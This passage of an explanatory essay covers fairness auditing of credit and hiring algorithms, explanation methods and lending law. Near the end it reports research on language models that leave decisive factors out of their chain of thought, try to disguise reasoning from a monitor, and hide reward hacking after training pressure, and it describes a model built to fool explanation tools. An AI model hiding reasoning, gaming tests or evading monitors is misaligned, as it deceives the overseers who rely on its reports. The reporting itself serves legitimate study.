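n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76] / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855.

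The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent probability. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Many employers have far fewer applicants. If the tool selects 15 of 50 men and 12 of 50 women, the ratio is again 0.80. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.87, and selecting one fewer would lower it to 0.73. If the true selection rates were 30 and 24 per cent, a test on samples this small would detect the gap only about one time in ten.

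Even 855 people per group are too few to tell whether an employer meets the four-fifths rule if the observed selection rates are 30 and 24 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.68 to 0.94, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the tool selects men more often, but not whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. With 100,000 people in each group, by contrast, even a difference between 30 and 29.5 per cent is statistically significant, although few people would call it discrimination. A sensible standard therefore includes a tolerance, a gap small enough to ignore.

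### Repeated checks

An employer or regulator that monitors a system continuously makes a mistake if it repeats an ordinary significance test as the figures come in, because each repeat adds to the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a tool treats men and women identically, and an auditor tests all the data so far after each of ten equal batches of applicants. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the ten tests is about 19 per cent. An auditor who never stopped testing would eventually be certain to find a "significant" disparity. An auditor who uses the results to decide when to stop can also keep testing until she gets the answer she wants.

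*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) develops sequential tests, which remain valid however often the auditor checks the results and whenever she chooses to stop. In a simplified version, she begins with one imaginary dollar and pairs each male applicant with a female applicant. For each pair, she bets 15 per cent of her money that the tool favours the man. She wins that amount if the tool selects only him and loses it if the tool selects only her. If it selects both or neither, her money stays the same.

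When the tool selects men and women at the same rate, the bets are fair, so she cannot expect to make money. The probability that her money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. She can therefore report a disparity as soon as it does, with no more than a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the true rates are 30 and 24 per cent, reaching 20 dollars takes roughly 670 pairs on average, though some audits would take far longer. A smaller gap would take more pairs. The best size of bet depends on the gap, which she does not know in advance.

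Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, add a tolerance, δ. Their auditor submits one applicant profile at a time to a credit model and, after each answer, computes

Λ = log (highest likelihood of the data if the gap exceeds δ / highest likelihood if it does not).

She declares a violation if Λ rises above an upper limit and compliance if it falls below a lower one. Otherwise she continues until she has used all the permitted queries.

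In the hiring example, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on δ, the gap the regulator tolerates. Each group has 855 people, and the observed rates are 30 and 24 per cent. If the regulator tolerates no gap, the data are about 50 times as likely under the best-fitting violation as under the best-fitting case of compliance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they are only about 1.1 times as likely, so the auditor has learned almost nothing about whether the employer complies.

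Pitsiorlas and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments on benchmark datasets. When a model's gap was close to the tolerance, the auditor often ran out of queries before reaching an answer. Tests of equal opportunity needed more data than tests of approval rates because only people with a good true outcome count towards equal opportunity. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat their stopping limits as practical settings and do not claim they guarantee an exact error rate.

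### Missing outcomes and bad luck

The equal-opportunity comparison of the two groups of borrowers required knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, but a real lender sees repayment only from people it approved. This is known as the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) describes it in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them.

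The missing outcomes can matter more than the recorded ones. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay, a success rate of 95 per cent. The lender approved every good borrower if all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, but only 570 of 970, or 59 per cent, if all 400 would have repaid. It cannot tell from its own records where the true share lies between these extremes.

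To fill in the missing outcomes, auditors often assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded features. Liu and colleagues show how to estimate the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on this assumption, but their method requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval. A lender that approves nobody below a strict cut-off breaks this condition. Approving a small random share of those applicants would restore it, but some of the loans would go bad. Kim doubts that many banks would agree to this, and adds that if most refused applicants are unqualified, a few random approvals may only seem to confirm the existing bias.

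Liu and colleagues also have a result that requires no assumptions about how the people who were refused would have turned out. It applies when the auditor measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in approval rates between two groups. In some cases the data show that the current rule falls short of what is achievable, whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues can then construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. This could matter in court, because an American employer can lose a disparate-impact case if a less discriminatory alternative would have served its needs. Liu and colleagues have not yet published applications to real data.

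Chance can also make a fair organisation appear to discriminate. If an employer's tool selects men and women at the same underlying rate of 27 per cent, and the employer receives 50 applications from each, one sex will have an impact ratio below 0.8 in nearly half of such samples. With 855 applications from each, this happens in about one in 200 samples. A regulator that applied the four-fifths rule mechanically would mostly flag small employers that had bad luck. If the tool is a language model that samples its answers, the sampling adds a second source of random variation.

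In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) treat an audit as a hypothesis test with a cap on the rate of false accusations. Their auditor compares the feeds that a platform produces for two hypothetical users, and finds a violation only if the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The regulator chooses the cap. With a lower cap, the audit accuses fewer innocent companies but misses more guilty ones.

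A cap of this kind does not account for events that harm many borrowers at once, such as a factory closure that puts many people from one ethnic group out of work. A larger sample won't help, because the resulting defaults have a common cause. A regulator that based penalties on outcomes would punish the lender for the closure unless it made an allowance. It could also fail to penalise a firm that deserves it, because a firm that knows it is being tested may behave differently, as Volkswagen did when it designed engine software to defeat emissions tests.

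### A target that measured the wrong thing

Audits have exposed serious faults that nobody noticed during design. In the best-known case, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that gave patients risk scores, which American health systems used to decide who received extra care. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' actual health and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

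This happened because the developers had trained the model to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model gave Black patients lower scores.

Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees doctors regularly and costs 9,000 dollars a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs 6,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above 8,000 dollars, and the model predicts costs perfectly, only the first patient will be admitted. Auditors who checked the predictions against actual costs would have found nothing wrong, and leaving race out of the inputs would not have helped.

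This supports Kim's view that bias can enter through social conditions, in this case unequal access to care. It also supports Kroll's demand that developers justify their design, since someone who asked why cost was used to measure illness could have seen the danger before any patient was affected. Obermeyer and colleagues had to link the scores to medical records to find the disparity, and they could explain it because they knew what the model had been trained to predict.

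### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The law covers tools whose output the employer relies on exclusively, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule human judgement.

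For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor computes the share of each group that scored above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. This law does not require any particular ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can comply with it but might still face a discrimination claim.

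*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of these audits. The researchers searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published up to early November 2024. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that over 98 per cent use applicant-tracking software, which is often automated. The companies without an audit may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

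In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The true picture could be better or worse, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, they could all belong to the group in question, and the tool could have selected none of them or all of them. The group's selection rate then lies between

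selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x).

Suppose a tool selected 80 of 200 known Asian applicants, or 40 per cent, while the most selected group had a rate of 50 per cent. The published ratio is 0.80. If another 100 applicants did not state their race and all of them were Asian, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 27 per cent, if none of them were selected, to 60 per cent, if all were. Its ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. Across the published audits, 70 per cent of impact ratios could fall below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. On the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28 per cent still could.

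The data was often poor in other ways. About one report in six used test data instead of real applications, and at least one auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. This is apparently why reports from different companies contained identical figures.

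The median is also a weak test. Suppose that men's and women's scores both follow bell curves with a median of 50, but the standard deviation is 10 for men and 7 for women. Half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 63, it will interview about 9.7 per cent of the men and 3.2 per cent of the women, a ratio of about 0.33.

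Lam and colleagues argue that an audit should end in a clear result, such as pass or fail, so that readers can act on it. This is risky without an agreed pass mark, as audits under Local Law 144 show. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor who declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

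Enforcement was weaker still. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its system "ineffective". The department mostly waited for complaints, but many never reached it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that operators at the city's 311 hotline misrouted 75 per cent of the test calls made by the Comptroller's staff. The department had also found only one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Department staff had neither used their own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

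The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It can fine employers up to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, so the fines for a tool in constant use could be large. Illinois has taken a different approach. Since January 2026, its amended Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

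### How much access auditors need

New York's auditors need little more than a spreadsheet of outcomes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should usually have more access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access includes the weights and internal calculations and lets the auditor retrain the model. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, deployment details and the developer's test results.

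One objection to black-box audits is that auditors have to guess which of countless inputs to try, so they tend to miss rare failures. They also cannot examine parts of the system separately, such as a filter that blocks certain inputs before they reach the model. A system may pass simple tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to those cases without fixing the fault.

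Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing company and writes the blog mathbabe, answered objections to black box auditing point by point in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She uses all the historical data she can get to see how the system treated real people, so she does not have to guess at inputs. She agrees that she cannot examine components separately or say how to repair them, but she considers neither part of an auditor's job, which is to establish whether something is going wrong. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only those that could be fixed. She also does not care what biased reasoning looks like as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests.

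The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. A complete file of past decisions gives an auditor much more than the ability to send queries does, and by Casper and colleagues' definitions it is closer to outside-the-box access. O'Neil gets such files because companies hire her or regulators insist. An outsider without that help does have to invent applicants and hope they are realistic.

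Few methods detect discrimination against a large group better than O'Neil's. The lending rule for the town with two districts looked harmless as written, but a count of its approvals would immediately show 90 people from one group and 10 from the other. Past decisions are less useful for finding faults in rare cases. If a model mishandles an unusual combination of features that only three applicants have ever had, the totals will barely change, but an auditor who can search the model directly may find the fault before more such people apply.

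Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves. They leave open which situations call for more access. Experiments by Pitsiorlas and colleagues partly answer this question for group disparities. Seeing a model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes greatly reduced the number of queries needed to compare approval rates, but it helped little when the gap between groups was close to the tolerance. It also did not consistently speed up tests of equal opportunity. Average scores are only a proxy for decisions, since two groups can have the same average score but different shares above the cut-off.

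Selection rates cannot show whether an employer had a business justification for its tool. Someone with fuller access therefore has to make the diagnosis, even if O'Neil is right that auditors should leave it to others.

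## What explanations of deep networks can show

An investigator who wants to know why a lender's model refuses so many people from one group can ask for the model itself. If it is a logistic regression, having the model is usually enough to begin a diagnosis, because each weight belongs to one recorded feature. A deep network's weights also specify its decision rule completely and exactly, but nobody can understand the rule by reading them.

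A toy network with two features, x₁ and x₂, and two internal units shows why. One unit computes x₁ − x₂ and the other computes x₂ − x₁. Each replaces a negative result with zero, and the network adds the two results, so its output is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The weight on x₁ is +1 in one unit and −1 in the other. An investigator cannot tell from either weight whether raising x₁ raises the output, because that depends on whether x₁ is already larger than x₂.

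For any applicant, each unit of this kind is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off units has its own linear formula. A layer of 100 units allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. A real network therefore combines a vast number of linear formulas, and it is hard to tell from the weights which formula applies to which applicants.

A post-hoc explanation is a simplified account of a complex model's behaviour, produced after training. A regulator might want one before launch, to see which features the model relies on and to withhold approval if zip code is among the main ones. An applicant might want one after a refusal, to learn which of her details counted against her and what she could change.

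### Dividing a score among the features

Feature attribution gives each feature a number, its share of the credit or blame for a score. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a team. Let v(S) be the model's average score when the features in the set S take the applicant's values and the others take values from a baseline, such as the training data or a typical approved borrower. With p features in all, the attribution to feature j is

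φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In other words, start from the baseline, switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and record how far the score moves when j switches. The attribution is the average of these movements over all possible orders.

Suppose a lender approves scores of 0.90 and above, and a typical approved borrower scores 0.92. A woman with large debts and one missed payment scores 0.70. An otherwise typical borrower would score 0.86 with her debts alone and 0.90 with her missed payment alone.

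| Order of switching | Change due to debts | Change due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 0.92 → 0.86, or −0.06 | 0.86 → 0.70, or −0.16 |
| Missed payment first | 0.90 → 0.70, or −0.20 | 0.92 → 0.90, or −0.02 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.13** | **−0.09** |

The two values add up to −0.22, exactly the difference between her score and the typical borrower's. Bringing her debts down to the typical level would raise her score by 0.20, to 0.90, and the lender would approve her. She might wrongly conclude from the −0.13 that her score would rise by only 0.13, to 0.83, and that she would still be refused. The attribution is correct, but it doesn't measure how much her score would change if she reduced her debts.

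### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that an attribution can fail to show even whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average baseline score, as in the example. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes of the score along a straight path from the baseline to the applicant.

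The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range the applicant is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and differently outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Suppose someone uses the attribution alone to judge whether the score rises or falls with a feature. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct judgement among all models whose score rises, and the sensitivity the lowest among all models whose score falls. Then

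specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no way of interpreting the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

The proof shows that any local behaviour can occur together with any attribution. For example, if a model whose only feature is income scores an applicant 0.6 and the baseline population 0.7 on average, completeness fixes income's attribution at −0.1. The attribution is the same whether the model's score rises or falls with income around the applicant's level.

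This result concerns guarantees, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about every network a lender might train. It also does not apply to linear models, and for very small changes the slope of the score at the applicant's own position gives the right answer. But experiments suggest the problem is common in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets, then moved individual features up and down by a tenth of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than guessing at identifying which direction would raise the output, or whether the feature mattered much. Simpler methods based on local slopes sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images.

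Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the loan example, a single run with typical debts would answer the woman's question. The number of runs grows quickly if she wants to consider several changes at once, but a lender can easily run a credit model thousands of times.

### Methods that disagree

Different attribution methods can give different answers about the same decision. If small changes in the woman's debts barely affect her score, a method based on the local slope will attribute almost nothing to them. Shapley values attribute −0.13 to her debts, and replacing them with typical ones changes her score by 0.20. All three results are correct, but a lender could choose whichever made its model look best.

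Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Most had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their work. They had no agreed way to resolve these disagreements and often used a favourite method.

A dishonest lender could go further by exploiting how LIME and SHAP work. Both methods probe a model with artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built to recognise the artificial cases and give them harmless answers, while it discriminated by race against real people. The explanations then showed an innocent feature as the main influence. An audit of real decisions could expose this trick, but a cryptographic commitment would not, because the part that recognises artificial cases belongs to the rule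 that the lender committed to.

### Reading a network's internal features

Attribution relates a network's inputs to its outputs. Researchers have also tried to interpret the values computed in between. A single unit often responds to many unrelated things, so they search for combinations of units that respond to one concept. They call such a combination a feature, a word also used for the network's inputs, such as the entries on an application form.

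In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how internal features led to particular answers in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. The tracing gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is too few for a lender that must explain every refusal.

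Internal features are more useful when the investigator already knows which concept to look for. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which job applicants to interview. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company, interview rates still differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks compared the network's internal values for different groups to find the directions associated with race and sex. Holding the values along those directions constant usually reduced the gaps to below one percentage point.

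This goes further than removing an input because it also affects what the network infers about race from a name or a college. It requires access to the weights, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have. The researcher also has to name the concept in advance. If a credit network has learned a harmful combination of zip code and bank, as in the town with two districts, researchers may not think to look for it.

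### Regulating a complex model through a simple summary

A summary that leaves out most of a model can still be useful if a regulator decides in advance what the summary must contain. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, tested this idea on American credit records. They sampled about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012 and set aside a fifth for testing. They used the rest, more than 200,000 borrowers, to train boosted trees that predicted from 518 variables who would repay over the next two years.

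They imagined a lender that wants only accurate predictions and a regulator that also wants minority and non-minority borrowers to have similar average scores. The regulator cannot follow 518 variables, so it runs a linear regression of the scores on five of them and looks only at the coefficients. It also tells the lender what those coefficients must be. The lender can then do as it likes with whatever the regression misses:

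new score = regulator's linear part + (lender's original score − its own linear part).

The choice of the five variables matters. A general explanation uses the variables that best predict repayment, such as the percentage of accounts on which the borrower has ever been late. A targeted explanation uses the variables that best predict whether someone belongs to a minority, such as the average credit limit on the borrower's cards. Blattner and colleagues compared both with a "simple" model, a linear regression on five variables that the regulator can read in full. The table shows the difference in approval rates between minority and non-minority borrowers if the lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85 per cent.

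| Model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general explanation constrained | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted explanation constrained | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

The targeted explanation almost eliminates the gap and reduces accuracy only a little more than the general one does. Predicting the average repayment rate for everyone would produce an error of about 0.130. The unconstrained trees remove 28 per cent of that error, the trees with a targeted explanation 21 per cent, and the lender's simple model 15 per cent.

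The paper's detailed results show that the simple model reduces the gap from 4.55 percentage points to 1.79 or 1.00, a much larger reduction than the 1.0 point given in the introduction. The simple model is nearly as fair as the trees with a general explanation, so its main weakness is its accuracy.

Blattner and colleagues also prove when a regulator should prefer a complex model with a constrained explanation. The complex model is better for the regulator if a few variables can describe the difference between the lender's ideal model and the regulator's more accurately than they can describe the regulator's ideal model itself. Suppose a company and its hiring manager agree about everything except how to treat gaps in a CV, which are more common among women. If the explanation covers the gaps, the company can correct how they are treated and let the manager keep the rest of a complicated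 model. An explanation that covers only college degrees won't help the company, however much of the manager's scoring it summarises.

A second test gave less clear results. The regulator cared about accuracy in a recession, in which borrowers like those recently refused a card would all default. Constraining either explanation reduced the error in a recession from 0.178 to about 0.156. The lender gave the recession a weight of 20 per cent, so its average error would be about 0.13 under either constraint and 0.123 with a simple model of its own choice. This lender would therefore prefer the simple model to the constrained trees.

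Blattner and colleagues used boosted trees in all of these tests, so the results offer no direct evidence about deep networks. The method uses only a model's scores and could be applied to a network, but the benefit might differ. They also had to estimate each borrower's race or ethnicity from names and addresses. The lender in their tests cares only about accuracy, but a lender that wanted to discriminate could do so through the part of the score that the five variables don't capture.

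Under the scheme of Gillis and colleagues, two of whom also wrote this study, a regulator can check before deployment whether the trained model meets the constraint. A regulator with data on race could instead measure the approval gap directly on test cases. The lender can also use the explanation to see which coefficients to change, and can comply without collecting data on race.

### Rudin's case for readable models

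In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the use of post-hoc explanations for serious decisions. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90 per cent of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

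Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features in a table. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will be arrested again. A program that she helped to develop searched for short lists of rules and found one that predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is male and aged 18 to 20,
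- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

A simple set of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one county in Florida. Rudin suggests a reason to expect such rules for other prediction problems. If many different models predict almost equally well, some of them are probably simple. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model when a readable one performs as well.

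Readable models also make mistakes in the data easier to catch. Rudin mentions a prisoner in New York who was denied parole after someone entered wrong information in his COMPAS questionnaire. With the list of three rules, he could have checked each answer that affected the prediction.

The credit data give Rudin some support. In the study by Blattner and colleagues, an ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.863, against 0.867 for boosted trees and 0.850 and 0.864 for two neural networks. The trees' flexibility added very little, and most of their advantage over the simple five-variable model came from using 518 variables. The results held when the researchers allowed ten or twenty variables, but the study did not include a search for the best readable model, as Rudin's methods do. However, a logistic regression with 518 weights isn't readable in any useful sense, though an expert can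 see what each weight does.

Rudin is right when a readable model comes close to the best opaque one, which a lender can check by building both. If the readable model would be much less accurate, and the regulator has a specific worry that a few variables can describe, Blattner and colleagues are right. A less accurate model also harms people, because the lender refuses more borrowers who would have repaid and approves more who will default.

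The two sides also have different audiences in mind. A partial summary of the model can be enough for a regulator who wants a smaller approval gap. An applicant needs an explanation that is true of her own case, and five regression coefficients fitted to the whole population may not describe it accurately.

### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can produce explanations in ordinary language, and many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI offers two models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and a smaller version, that label online content under a policy the user supplies and show their full reasoning. A lender could likewise give a model its credit policy and file the reasoning with each decision. The text would read like an official's reasons, but it might not describe what determined the answer. OpenAI's technical report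 on the two models has a section on hallucinated chains of thought.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers change something in the input. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

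Models also leave factors out of their stated reasoning when they make ordinary decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* searched for factors that changed decisions without appearing in the reasoning as a justification, and found that some models favour loan applications in flawless English. Karvonen and Marks read the reasoning behind the biased interview decisions and found no sign that race or sex had played a part, so an auditor who had only that reasoning would have cleared the models.

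Written reasoning is more reliable when the model can't do the task without it. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which models had to solve hard science questions while making their reasoning look like it was about a different subject. A second model tried to detect the deception. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not evade detection without help, because they needed the text to work out the answer. This is only modestly reassuring for lending, because a model can probably judge a short loan application without writing anything down, and may add its reasons after it has in effect decided.

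Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for cheating also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheating here meant reward hacking, or finding shortcuts that earn a high mark without doing the task properly. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If total cheating rose in line with the signs of it, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common.

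In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run did not involve decisions about people, but a lender could easily make a similar mistake. If it trained a model to stop mentioning an applicant's neighbourhood, the model might still use that information but omit it from its reasons.

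Newer designs may also do more of their computation internally, so their written reasoning has to contain less of it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it operate outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models.

A lender can test a stated reason in the same way as an attribution, by changing the relevant fact and running the model again. If the stated reason is a missed payment, removing the missed payment from the application should usually change the decision. The same application can get different answers on different runs, so the lender has to run each version several times. Testing stated reasons will not reveal unstated ones, so an auditor also has to vary facts that do not appear in the reasoning.

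### What the law requires lenders to explain

European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret.

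The agency had this duty even though the phone company made the final decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court had ruled in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

An Austrian court had already ordered the agency to explain itself, and a court in Vienna had to decide what would satisfy that order. The Vienna court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different entries received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the explanation. There was reason for suspicion, because the information the agency had given her indicated very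 good credit.

The Court of Justice instead ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the woman's data, in a form that lets her "understand and challenge the automated decision". A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the person's rights against the company's. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera (private) procedure.

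The Court's suggestion fits the mathematical results well. A deep network's weights would be useless to the woman, and Shapley values could mislead her about what to change. The agency can rerun any kind of model with different data to see how the result would change, but it still has to choose which changes to report. Telling her that she would have passed if she were ten years older would be accurate but wouldn't help her pass, although it might give her grounds for a complaint.

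Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and its official commentary adds that they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated in 2022 that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty, and in 2023 that they cannot just tick the nearest reason on a sample form. The duty comes from the act and the regulation, so it does not depend on those statements.

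The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons from a score. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These are two different baselines, and they can give different reasons. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 20 points for her level of debt and 15 for her time in her job:

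| | Debt | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 |
| Average of people who just passed | 40 | 30 |
| Shortfall against them | **20** | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 32 |
| Shortfall against them | 10 | **17** |

Her main problem is debt by the first comparison and time in her job by the second, even though the scorecard is readable. With a deep network, the lender must also decide how to divide the score among factors that interact, so it has even more freedom to choose which factor to call the main problem.

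The notice does not have to tell the applicant how to qualify. Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" can be a sufficient reason. The notice may not tell her how many more months she needs, although the lender could find out by rerunning its model with longer periods of employment.

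## Recalibrating a system that is already in use

Lenders adjust their credit scores when borrowers stop behaving as the scores predict. This can change who gets a loan even if the lending policy stays the same, so an applicant who learns why a lender refused her and reapplies a year later may face a different decision rule.

### Calibration and drift

A score is calibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies at every level. For a score s(x) that estimates the probability of default, this means

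P(default | s(x) = p) = p for every p.

Of all the applicants with a score of 0.20, for example, one in five defaults.

Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUC measures. A score that gave every applicant the average default rate would be calibrated but could not tell good borrowers from bad ones. Halving every score in a calibrated system would leave the ranking intact but make the predicted risks too low. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model meant to predict which thyroid cancers would resist radioactive iodine. It ranked patients from a new location well, with an AUC near 0.90, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. A good ranking is enough for a lender with money for exactly 500 loans, but a lender that refuses everyone above a certain probability of default also needs calibration.

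Drift can break calibration through the outcomes. In a recession, people with the same income and debts default more often. It can also come from a change in who applies, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose that half of the applicants with a score of 0.20 are salaried and default 10 per cent of the time, while the other half are self-employed and default 30 per cent of the time. The model has no field for self-employment. If the self-employed share rises to three-quarters, the default rate at that score rises from 20 to 25 per cent. (A lender that rents its model runs the further risk that the provider changes it.)

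### Four repairs

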